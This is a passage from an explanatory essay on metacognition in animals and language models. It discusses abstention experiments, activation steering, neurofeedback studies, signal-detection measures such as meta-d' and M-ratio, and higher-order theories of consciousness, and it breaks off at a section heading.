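The third phase used *activation steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal activity to see how its behavior changes. Kumaran and colleagues needed access to that activity, so they used Gemma. They built the vector as follows:

1. They took questions from the second phase that Gemma had answered correctly, and calculated the gap between its confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining.
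2. They selected 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one, with the four answer positions about equally common in both groups.
3. They averaged Gemma's activity at the end of the prompt over each group, and subtracted the small-gap average from the large-gap average.

They then added this vector to Gemma's activity, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The vector clearly affects abstention, but it is less clear whether it does so by changing the model's confidence in its answers.

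The two groups of trials used to build the vector differed in Gemma's confidence in its best answer (averaging 0.64 and 0.29), but also in its confidence in abstaining (0.12 and 0.27). The vector might therefore act directly on the tendency to reply with a 5. Kumaran and colleagues used trials with an abstain option because a steering vector should come from the context in which researchers will use it. This is common practice, but it does not separate the two explanations.

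They tried to separate them with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave the most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when 5 was more probable than any of the names. The intermediate step in the analysis was the change in the gap between those same probabilities, which will explain most of the effect almost by definition, whatever caused the change. The rise in confidence in the real answers is not independent evidence either, because the five probabilities must add up to 1. If the vector only made a 5 less likely, the names would automatically become more likely.

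Steering had its largest effect in the middle layers. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma represents confidence before it computes its output, but a tendency to abstain could also form there. A better test would be to build the vector from forced trials, which have no fifth option. If that vector also changed how often Gemma abstained, it could not be acting only on the fifth response. Researchers could also make 5 a real answer and 1 the abstain response, to see whether the vector changes how often Gemma chooses 5 or how often it abstains.

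Silencing part of a rat's brain left its average waiting time about the same, but its waiting times predicted its accuracy less well. Steering Gemma mainly changed how often it answered, as a shift in its criterion for answering would. Its accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%. To copy the rat experiment, researchers would have to remove the confidence signal from the network instead of raising or lowering it. If Gemma then abstained as often as before, but no longer on the questions it was likely to get wrong, the result would be much stronger evidence that it uses the signal.

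### Stated thresholds

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, and varied the threshold from 0 to 100 percent. The models had to judge their confidence silently and output a single number. This time a 5 meant asking a better-informed model for advice, which avoids the ambiguity of the second phase.

All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, and their confidence on the forced trials still predicted which questions they declined. But they did not follow the instruction literally. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

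stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. Told to answer if it was more than 50% confident, it needed a confidence of 82% to be as likely to answer as not. DeepSeek came closest to giving its confidence and the stated threshold equal weight.

Each 10-point increase in the threshold also made GPT-4o's answers only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. A model with well-calibrated confidence that followed the rule would get at least 90% of its answers right at a threshold of 90%.

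With the original instructions, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Most of the paraphrases worked fairly well. Still, a model that applies a threshold only when the prompt is worded the right way is less reliable at it than an average over successful prompts suggests.

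### Stated confidence as a second signal

After the forced trials, Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the output probabilities did, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. It still improved the prediction of abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for the output probabilities, though the improvement was tiny for DeepSeek in the fourth phase.

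Kumaran and colleagues suggest that abstention depends partly on a second-order evaluation, in which the model assesses its answer instead of only registering how strongly it favors that answer, but they say their results don't establish this. Surface cues could also link stated confidence to abstention by influencing both. Ackerman found that models' confidence ratings followed such cues closely, and that the models also used them when deciding whether to pass. If a question's apparent difficulty lowers a model's stated confidence and makes it more likely to abstain, confidence and abstention will help predict each other even if neither depends on an assessment of the answer.

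Gemma's activity at the end of the question, before it had read the options, predicted neither its stated confidence nor its output probabilities, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Its activity just before it answered predicted both. The cues would therefore have to be at least partly in the options, for example in a name that looks out of place. The influence of stated confidence may also help explain why the models did worse than a plain threshold, since they would be mixing a fairly good signal with a poor one.

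### Reporting and controlling internal activity

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a model can respond to its own internal activity. The study adapted *neurofeedback*, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and try to change it. A model read a series of sentences, each labeled 0 or 1 depending on how strongly it had activated the model's network in a particular direction, meaning a weighted combination of the network's internal values. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence, or write a sentence that would earn a given label.

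One of the directions separated descriptions of moral behavior from descriptions of immoral behavior. Others were *principal components*, which capture as much of the variation in the network's activity as possible but often have no obvious meaning. Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels better as it saw more examples. It did best with the moral direction, and did better with components that captured more of the variation. It still did much worse than an ideal observer of its activity could. When writing sentences, it also had the most control over the moral direction. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

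Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that an outsider could do these tasks from the text alone. If the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness, anyone can write another sentence about kindness, which will produce a similar response in the network. Aoki and colleagues require *privileged access*, meaning that the model must use information that nobody could get from its inputs and outputs. In their example, a model seemed able to identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. Further tests showed that it was inferring the temperature from the style of its text. It reported a high temperature whenever the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence, and another model could judge the temperature just as well.

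In a stricter version of the test by Aoki and colleagues, the model had to repeat the same sentence 50 times. After each repetition it received a score based on its internal activity, which it was supposed to maximize without being told what the score measured. Since the sentence never changed, the model could raise the score only by changing how it processed the sentence. Aoki and colleagues tested four models, including two that could control their activity according to Ji-An and colleagues. On a set of neutral sentences, the measured activity became more positive over time whether the score rewarded this, penalized it or was random. The feedback had a significant effect in some comparisons, but the effects were small and varied between models and types of sentence.

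This is good evidence that the earlier results don't require privileged access, at least for control. It is weaker evidence that models lack such access, because a model might monitor its activity well and still be unable to change it while repeating a sentence. A model might choose sentences by working out from the conversation what raises the score, choose them by consulting its own activity, or change how it processes any sentence, whoever wrote it. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) rules out the second possibility by having a different model write the sentences. The study found limited control, as its title indicates.

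*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested monitoring in Gemma and Llama models by directly altering the internal states that their reports were supposed to describe. If the models were only matching patterns in the text, their reports should have stayed the same. The reports changed, which the researchers call preliminary evidence of monitoring. But altering a model's internal state can also change how it interprets the text, which would change its reports even if they were based only on the text.

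The test of privileged access also applies to abstention. If Gemma abstains because of its own uncertainty, its confidence should predict its abstentions better than another model's confidence does. Kumaran and colleagues ran a similar test, measuring each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs. The other three models' own confidence improved predictions of when they would abstain, beyond what difficulty alone predicted. However, the order of the options varied across GPT-4o's runs, while each model's confidence came from a single order. A fair comparison would use GPT-4o's confidence on the same version of each question.

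## Measuring how well confidence tracks correctness in animals and AI models

If one monkey declines 10% of its trials and another declines 40%, the second may be better at noticing when it is likely to be wrong, or it may just dislike time-outs more. The opt-out rate depends on both sensitivity to likely errors and willingness to decline, as does a language model's abstention rate.

*Dolphins on the witness stand?*, Goldsmith and Koriat's 2003 commentary on the dolphin and monkey experiments, makes this criticism by comparing the animals with a witness in court. A witness recalls something, judges how likely it is to be right, and then decides whether to say it. Her performance depends on how much she remembers, how well she can tell her correct memories from her false ones (monitoring), how sure she wants to be before she speaks (control policy), and how closely her decision to speak follows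 her judgment (control sensitivity).

Goldsmith and Koriat measure people's confidence separately from their decisions to answer. Participants answer every question and rate their confidence, and they also answer under rules that let them withhold answers. Students' decisions to answer follow their confidence almost perfectly, but this may not hold for elderly people or clinical groups. The animal experiments had no separate measure of confidence, and their two-criterion model assumes that an animal declines whenever its memory or impression is weak. An animal that fails such a test may be unable to monitor its memory, or may monitor it without acting on the result.

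Goldsmith and Koriat suggested using hesitation and wavering, which the dolphin Natua had shown, as a measure of confidence. An experimenter could then change the reward for accuracy and check whether the animal's criterion moved while its confidence stayed the same. Researchers have since used waiting times as such a measure in rats and monkeys.

### From a table to a curve

The measures all start from a table of confidence by correctness. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

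| | System A: correct | System A: wrong | System B: correct | System B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 56 | 9 | 63 | 15 |
| Low confidence | 14 | 21 | 7 | 15 |

The *type-2 hit rate* is the share of correct answers that came with high confidence: 80% for A and 90% for B. The *type-2 false-alarm rate* is the share of errors that came with high confidence: 30% for A and 50% for B. Type-2 d′ has the same form as ordinary d′:

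type-2 d′ = z(type-2 hit rate) − z(type-2 false-alarm rate).

This gives 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37 for A and 1.282 − 0 = 1.28 for B. The systems separate correct answers from errors about equally well and differ mainly in bias, because B has a lower threshold for confidence. If confidence follows bell curves, raising B's threshold until it was confident on only 56 correct answers would leave it confident on about 10 errors, one more than A. With only 30 errors each, chance alone could also produce a difference in type-2 d′ much larger than the 0.09 seen here.

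The same calculation works for abstentions if forced trials show which questions a model can answer correctly. If GPT-4o's answers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment stayed the same when it could abstain, it answered 47% of the questions it could get right and 37% of those it would get wrong. This gives a type-2 d′ of 0.26, compared with 0.94 for its confidence on forced trials. In Goldsmith and Koriat's terms, GPT-4o had poor control sensitivity.

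A simpler measure counts how often confidence and correctness agree. System B does slightly better on this, with 78 agreements to A's 77, because it is usually both right and confident. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's claims about whether it knew an answer matched its actual correctness 90.7% of the time, the highest rate of the three commercial models tested. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by always claiming to know. Its type-2 d′ was 0.68, the lowest of the three.

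A confidence scale with more than two levels provides several cut-offs, each with its own hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting these pairs gives the *type-2 ROC curve*, and the area under it is the AUROC. The area doesn't depend on any one cut-off, but it does depend on how finely the subject uses the scale. With only two levels, straight lines join the single point to the corners of the graph, and the areas for A and B are 0.75 and 0.70. Smooth curves based on two bell curves of equal width would pass through the same points, with areas of 0.83 and 0.82. The coarse scale lowers both scores and exaggerates the difference between them.

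### Correcting for how hard the task is

AUROC also depends on how well the subject does the task itself. Stronger evidence widens the gap in confidence between correct answers and errors, as in the signature of confidence. For an unbiased subject that makes the best use of one noisy impression, the area is

AUROC = [Φ(d′/√2) − A²] / [2A(1 − A)]

where A = Φ(d′/2) is its accuracy, and Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a proportion. The formula gives 0.66 when d′ is 1, 0.80 when it is 2 and 0.90 when it is 3. A subject could therefore seem to know itself better just because its task became easier.

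Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed *meta-d′* to solve this problem. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. Suppose a subject has a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of 0.66. An ideal observer would need a d′ of only 1 to do as well, so meta-d′ is about 1. The *M-ratio*,

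M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′,

is then about 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that confidence makes full use of the evidence behind the choice.

Researchers fit meta-d′ to the whole pattern of ratings rather than to the AUROC. They find the meta-d′ and confidence cut-offs that make the observed ratings most probable, while keeping the ratio of the ideal observer's criterion for choosing between the answers to its sensitivity equal to the subject's own ratio.

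The method assumes that the subject chooses between two alternatives and that its impressions of each form bell curves of equal width. Type-2 d′ instead assumes that confidence forms one bell curve for correct answers and another for errors, which *How to measure metacognition* warns is unlikely. The choice of assumption matters for systems A and B. If their questions had two possible answers and they favored neither, both would have a d′ of 1.05, and meta-d′ would be 2.3 for A and 2.4 for B. Both M-ratios would be above 2, which no observer could achieve using only the evidence behind its choices.

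### Monkeys, rats and people

In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, Cai and colleagues disrupted the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and calculated M-ratios from waiting times. Four macaques did the picture task and the video-memory task for 20 days each. Every monkey's average M-ratio was above zero on both tasks.

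A stricter check compared each monkey's scores with those expected from a monkey with no self-knowledge, estimated by shuffling the pairings of confidence and correctness. On the picture task, each monkey's M-ratio was higher than at least 94% of the shuffled scores. On the memory task, it was higher than only 79 to 86% of them, so the M-ratio is convincing evidence of self-knowledge on that task only when the four monkeys are taken together. A simpler correlation between confidence and correctness gave stronger results, with every monkey at or above the 97th percentile of shuffled scores on both tasks.

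The early magnetic pulse lowered the M-ratio in both monkeys that received it, though it stayed above zero. Cai and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on people, in which three pulses between 250 and 450 milliseconds after the stimulus changed how confident participants were but not how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. The difference in timing, rather than a difference between the species, may explain why the pulses affected bias in people but sensitivity in monkeys.

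Waiting times also add noise. Cai and colleagues counted a monkey as confident if it was still waiting when the required time had passed, but that time varied unpredictably. A monkey willing to wait six seconds would count as confident on a trial that required four and as unconfident on one that required eight. This noise probably lowers the M-ratio. In Lak and colleagues' rats, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex reduced type-2 sensitivity without a clear change in bias.

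### Language models with two choices

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three language models tasks that suit meta-d′. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

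| Model | Task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Missing word | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing word | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
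| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing word | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

GPT-5's AUROC varies a lot between tasks, but its M-ratio hardly changes. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek has a higher AUROC when judging positive and negative sentences than Mistral has when judging speech and writing, but DeepSeek's M-ratio is lower.

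Servajean and Servajean attribute such conflicts to d′, which had a correlation of 0.9 with AUROC. Coarse use of the confidence scale must also contribute. Mistral used essentially two of the five levels outside the first task. On the missing-word task, an ideal observer with Mistral's d′ would reach an AUROC of 0.70, and one with its meta-d′ would reach 0.64. Mistral scored 0.55, and its use of so few levels probably explains most of the gap from 0.64.

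In a second experiment, the prompt described one of the two answers as risky, and the models mostly became more reluctant to give that answer. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's criterion was 0.13 standard deviations below the midpoint when the prompt mentioned no risk. It moved to 1.21 below when one answer was risky and 1.00 above when the other was. The experiment covered half of the test that Goldsmith and Koriat wanted for animals, because the models did not rate their confidence in these trials. Sensitivity also did not always stay constant as willingness changed. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ differed by about 40% between some conditions.

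### Open questions and the gain from abstaining

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't have a fixed pair of possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that meta-d′ is undefined for such questions. Some researchers treat "correct" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but then calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence by correctness. The M-ratio is therefore bound to be close to 1, and departures from 1 mainly reflect a difference in width between the confidence curves for correct and wrong answers.

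Cacioli instead measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness:

information captured = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H is the entropy of correctness, which is 0.88 bits for a system that is right 70% of the time. I is the average drop in that entropy once the confidence level is known. In the earlier example, A's confidence captures 19% of the information and B's captures 15%. The measure doesn't assume bell curves and works with any number of options, but with only two confidence levels it still depends on where the cut-off lies.

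Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 5,000 trivia questions. Confidence was the average log-probability of the words in each answer. It captured 30% of the information for Llama-3-8B-Base, 26% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 21% for Mistral 7B and 15% for Gemma-2-9B. All four did worst on science and technology. Raising the sampling temperature reduced accuracy but hardly changed the information captured in three of the models.

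The models that captured more information also gained more from abstaining. When a program kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 63% to 80% for Gemma. Cacioli reports that ranking the four models by information and by gain produced the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. However, the models had unequal room to improve. A perfect ranking of its answers would have added 48 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Base but only 37 for Gemma. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved the largest share of its possible gain, at 59%, compared with 55% for Llama-3-8B-Base and 47% for Gemma. By this measure, Gemma still gains least of these three, but the two rankings no longer match perfectly.

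These results also depend on marking the answers correctly. Cacioli had earlier reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. But the marking program had been rejecting correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, which penalized Mistral most. After the program was corrected, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56% and the information it captured fell from 33% to 21%. Cacioli withdrew the claim. The corrected program still makes mistakes, and about 18% of the answers it rejects are right.

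### The scale, the number format and fine-tuning

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether the choice of confidence scale affects the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three most common numbers made up 78 to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. All seven models had a higher M-ratio on a scale from 0 to 20. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 gave worse results, because the models kept giving numbers close to 100.

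Dai and Wang calculate d′ from confidence and correctness, so Cacioli's objection applies to their M-ratios. Their meta-d′ is essentially type-2 d′ at a fixed cut-off, and its value for GPT-5.2 rose only from 1.84 to 1.92. The cut-offs were at 90% and 95% of the scale, where the numbers a model uses most often may fall differently on the two scales. The clustering on round numbers is well supported, but the advantage of the shorter scale still needs to be confirmed with a measure that covers all cut-offs.

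A related problem affects *quantization*, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave the same 3,000 questions to a compressed and a 16-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Compression appeared to change which subjects the model monitored best. The M-ratio for arts and literature was 0.61 in the compressed version and 1.54 in the 16-bit version, while for geography it was 1.21 and 0.80. The paper reports a rank correlation of zero between the two versions, though the correlation calculated from its published values is −0.2. When ranked by AUROC, however, the four subjects were in the same order in both versions.

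The instability probably comes from the M-ratio rather than the model. The questions were open-ended, and Cacioli's later work rejects the M-ratio for such questions. The d′ values were also below 0.9, and because the M-ratio divides by d′, a small and uncertain d′ magnifies any error. The study had used M-ratios from the compressed version to decide that the model needed extra training on science. In the 16-bit version, however, science already had one of the highest M-ratios, and the training did not raise its meta-d′.

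Park and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. Their method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. A copy earns one point for a correct answer and one for correctly predicting whether its answer will be right. Rewarding only the prediction would encourage the model to give wrong answers and predict that they will be wrong.

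Type-2 d′ rose in all five open models, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 on the same test. Accuracy also rose in four of the models, which could have made their errors easier to detect. But in Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy fell by a point while type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93, so higher accuracy can't explain the whole effect. The models also improved in a format they had not trained on, where they could reply "I don't know" to the question itself.

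Park and colleagues then taught a model fictional facts, so that it could not rely on its familiarity with real topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia raised its type-2 d′ on the fictional questions from 0.20 to 0.65. However, the model had studied only half of the fictional questions and got about half of them right. If the test mixed studied and new questions, the model could have achieved this gain by recognizing the ones it had studied. Its confidence would still be useful, but it would reflect familiarity with the question rather than access to the answer.

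### Why scores do not compare across species and models

The number of possible answers affects AUROC even when self-knowledge is perfect. Suppose a subject knows half the answers, guesses the rest, and always knows when it is guessing. With two options, a third of its correct answers are lucky guesses made with low confidence, and its AUROC is 0.83. With four options the AUROC is 0.90, and with ten it is 0.95. A monkey choosing between two pictures and a model choosing among ten options could therefore have equally good self-knowledge but different scores.

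Mixing easy and hard questions can also raise the score. Suppose half the questions in a two-choice test are easy (95% correct) and half are hard (55% correct), and the subject is confident on exactly the easy ones. Its d′ over the whole test is 1.35, but its meta-d′ is 2.45, which gives an M-ratio of 1.8. Yet within each kind of question, its confidence doesn't separate correct answers from errors. Animal researchers can hold difficulty steady by adjusting the stimulus as the animal improves. But trivia questions range from famous capitals to obscure dates, so a high type-2 score may only mean that a model can recognize obscure questions.

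Methods of eliciting confidence also differ. A rat gives up time to express confidence, while a language model can write "95" without giving up anything. The same model can also get different scores on the same questions depending on whether its confidence is measured by what it states or by its output probabilities. The M-ratio corrects for task performance under its assumptions, but Servajean and Servajean note recent evidence that it still depends somewhat on both d′ and bias. Comparisons are safest when the questions, number of options, accuracy and confidence scale are all the same.

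### What an ideal observer needs to know

A high M-ratio does not show metarepresentation. Maniscalco and Lau's ideal observer bases both its choice and its confidence on a single noisy impression. It has an M-ratio of 1 without representing its choice or its impression as a mental state. An animal that relied only on the reward it had learned to expect from each impression could score just as well.

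A subject that did examine its own decision might have an M-ratio below 1, because some information could be lost between the decision and the process that assessed it. A ratio above 1 requires information that the choice did not use, such as evidence that arrived afterwards or a clue to the question's difficulty, but that information can be entirely about the world rather than about the subject's own decision.

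For language models, a high score may not show that the model uses the signal. In Cacioli's experiment, a program, not the model, chose which answers to keep, so the scores measure how much a researcher can learn from the model's output probabilities. An opt-out test is needed to find out whether the model itself acts on that information.

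## What abstaining machines represent and what higher-order theories require

Two machines, like two animals, can decline the same questions for different reasons. Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Some researchers use the word whenever a model reviews and revises its output, while others reserve it for a model that judges its competence from its own internal representations. Comparing mechanisms is therefore more useful than asking whether a model has metacognition. Each of the main ways to make a machine abstain roughly corresponds to one of the explanations of animal behavior.

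### Thresholds, abstain classes and confidence heads

A threshold on output probability loosely resembles response competition, in which an animal declines because no answer is strong enough to win. A probability is a share of a total, so the machine's choice depends on how strong the best answer is relative to the others, while the animal's depends on how strong the best answer is on its own. Suppose two answers each have a strength of 0.5 (in a network, the exponential of the logit). Each has a probability of 50%, so a machine with a threshold of 60% declines, but an animal whose opt-out response has a fixed strength of 0.2, as in the response-strength model, answers. If the strengths are 0.15 and 0.05 instead, the stronger answer has a probability of 75%, so the machine answers and the animal declines.

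A language model that can reply "I abstain" is closer to this animal, because that reply competes with the answers inside the same network. If a threshold instead determines when a model abstains, an engineer can raise it from 60% to 90% without changing the network.

Adding an abstain class, as Deep Gamblers does, is more like learned avoidance. The network learns which inputs tend to go badly and abstains when it meets similar ones, much as a dolphin might learn to escape tones near 2,100 Hz. Fine-tuning a language model on examples of "I don't know" can have the same effect. But in supervised training, the loss depends on the correct class even when the network abstains, so training can correct a network that abstains on cases it would have got right. An animal that declines a trial never finds out what answering would have brought, so it may go on avoiding that kind of trial long after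 it has become good at them, unless forced trials teach it otherwise. Reinforcement learning puts a language model closer to the animal's position, because it rewards only the responses the model produces.

The closest thing to a monitor is a head that engineers train to predict the system's own correctness, such as ConfidNet. It predicts a fact about the classifier as well as the image, since the right output for the same photograph changes if the classifier improves. On a view like Shea's, this prediction might count as a very simple representation of a representation.

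The head could still succeed without learning much about the classifier. Suppose two networks make partly different errors on the same photographs. If the head has only learned which photographs are hard, it will predict both networks' errors about equally well. If it does better on the network it was built for, it has learned something specific to that network. But this might only be which kinds of photograph the network gets wrong, which an outside observer could also learn. Yax and colleagues found both patterns in language models, whose trained confidence followed accuracy on familiar material and consistency on other material. Steyvers and Peters mention other work suggesting that language models predict their own behavior better than another model's, which some researchers interpret as privileged access.

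A monitor also has to influence the system it monitors. A monkey's signal changes what the monkey does, but in many of these systems an outside program reads the head's output while the network goes on answering as before.

Engineers have a large advantage over psychologists because they can read the loss function and record every internal value. A psychologist must infer an animal's inner variables from its behavior and a few recorded neurons, and the animal's training history can matter in ways that are easy to miss. Beran's monkeys, for instance, had once earned food for the joystick movement they later used to decline.

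Engineers can't tell from the loss function whether a head relies on blurred edges, rare objects or a small gap between two logits, so they have to examine the network. Companies also keep much of the training of their largest language models secret, so outside researchers often have to guess how a model was trained, as Ackerman did with OpenAI's models.

### Which animal controls carry over

The experiments that separate explanations of animal behavior can in principle do the same for machines. The table compares four of them.

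| Control | What it tests in animals | Closest result in machines |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar material | Whether declining depends on habits tied to particular stimuli | Confidence transferred, but followed consistency more than accuracy (Yax and colleagues) |
| Removal of surface cues | Whether the animal declines whatever looks hard | A weak link between answering and being correct remained, with partial correlations of at most 0.3 (Ackerman) |
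| Withheld feedback | Whether the animal learns from the outcome of each response | No real counterpart yet |
| Selective disruption | Whether confidence and choice depend on partly separate mechanisms | Steering changed how often Gemma abstained, but did not remove its confidence signal (Kumaran and colleagues) |

Language models usually take opt-out tests without feedback, but this does not reproduce the control used with animals, because such a test resembles one on a monkey that has already had years of ordinary training. A proper counterpart would train a model to abstain while giving it only a total score for each block of questions, and would measure how long the model took to decline the right ones.

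Reinforcement learning in language models suggests that a reward learner can eventually cope with delayed, pooled feedback. Developers often give a language model a single reward for a response of several hundred words, without indicating which words led to it, and the model still improves. However, the monkeys had far fewer trials than a language model has in training.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) reports experiments that selectively disrupt an artificial system. One experiment tests for a dissociation between task performance ("doing") and how well the system's confidence separates correct answers from errors ("knowing"). Such a dissociation is unsurprising if an engineer added a module to compute confidence, since removing that module should leave the answers intact. It would be more informative in a language model that had learned to abstain without a purpose-built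 monitor, because nobody would have designed the separation.

### What higher-order theories claim

Researchers also care about uncertainty monitoring because of what it might reveal about *phenomenal consciousness*. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste salt. Knowing that an animal is awake, and that it perceives and reacts to things around it, does not settle whether it is phenomenally conscious.

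Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious because of a higher-order representation directed at it, which can be a thought about the state or something more like a perception of it (Carruthers and Gennaro 2026, *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Michel's example in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* is that someone who is totally unaware of perceiving an apple does not consciously perceive it. If people are aware of perceiving the apple because they represent themselves as perceiving it, conscious perception requires a representation of the perception as well as one of the apple.

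First-order theorists such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye reject higher-order theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes their approach as explaining conscious experience mainly by states directed at the world. For Dretske and Tye, a perception with the right kind of detail is conscious if the animal can use it to form beliefs and make decisions. An opt-out test therefore has little to do with consciousness on their view. Natua could be conscious of a tone simply because he hears it and uses it to choose a paddle, whether or not he ever declines.

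Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, describes several variants of higher-order theory, including some in which the first-order and higher-order contents belong to the same mental state. The most important difference for monkeys and machines is whether a theory requires a thought about the first-order state or only a mechanism that sorts reliable perception from noise.

### If consciousness requires a thought

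Carruthers defended a theory of the more demanding kind in 2000. He explains in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* that a perception becomes conscious when it is available to a faculty that can form beliefs about that perception, even if the faculty doesn't form one every time. Because of this availability, a perception of green also represents the experience of green.

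Carruthers supports the theory with evidence that people have two visual systems. One guides movements, such as shaping the hand to grasp a cup, and the other supports beliefs and plans. Both represent the world in fine detail, but people are conscious only of what the planning system provides. Carruthers thinks first-order theories can't explain why being available for planning should make a perception conscious. The same question arises for his own theory, in which being available to thoughts about experience makes a perception conscious. He answers with a theory of meaning in which what a state represents depends partly on what other systems can do with it.

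It is hard to tell from monkeys' behavior whether they have such thoughts. In the 1990s, Petra Stoerig and Alan Cowey tested monkeys that lacked the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. This left them blind in half their visual field, in roughly the same way as people with *blindsight*, who can often guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. A monkey learned to press a key when no light appeared in its normal field. It pressed the same key when a light appeared in its blind field, although other tests showed that it could respond to such lights.

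Carruthers argues that the monkey used the key only to indicate that no light was there, which is a judgment about the world, rather than to report "I don't see anything". The fifth option in Kumaran and colleagues' test could also be read either way.

If this kind of theory is correct, opting out is evidence of consciousness in a monkey only if the monkey declines because of a thought about its own state, and Carruthers's first-order explanation involves no such thought. He concluded that probably few animals, if any, were phenomenally conscious on his theory, but said he would accept that chimpanzees or dolphins were conscious if they turned out to have higher-order thoughts. He also thinks little else depends on whether animals are conscious. For example, a person and a monkey each pick a red fruit because they see that it is red and take it to be ripe, and the person's awareness of having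 an experience adds nothing to the explanation. His conclusion about animals belongs to his earlier theory, since by 2019 Comstock was describing his position as one on which phenomenal consciousness needs no second-order representation.

Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. According to Comstock, Rocco Gennaro infers from the similarity between people's and animals' behavior that the animals also have thoughts about themselves. His argument depends on the same disputed reports from people as Smith's.

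Comstock thinks metacognition is conscious by definition, because he cannot see how anyone could survey their own thoughts without being conscious of doing so. But he recognizes that many researchers now apply the word to unconscious processes. On his definition, a researcher would have to show that an animal was conscious of its own thoughts before calling its behavior metacognitive, so an opt-out response alone would not be enough.

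If consciousness requires a thought that one is in a certain state, an abstaining machine does not meet that requirement either. A threshold, an abstain class and a confidence head all involve numbers that affect whether the machine answers, but none of these numbers is such a thought.

A language model is a harder case because it can write "I'm not sure I remember this", which has the right content. But it could produce that sentence by imitation, without being in the state it describes, and the theory requires both a real first-order state and a representation of that state. Steyvers and Peters add that language models are worse than people at distinguishing their own beliefs from a speaker's when they interpret uncertain statements. This is a reason to doubt that they reliably represent a belief as their own.

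A monkey clearly perceives things but may have no thoughts about perceiving them. A language model easily produces statements about its own states, but it is unclear whether it has the states that would make those statements true.

### If consciousness requires sorting perception from noise

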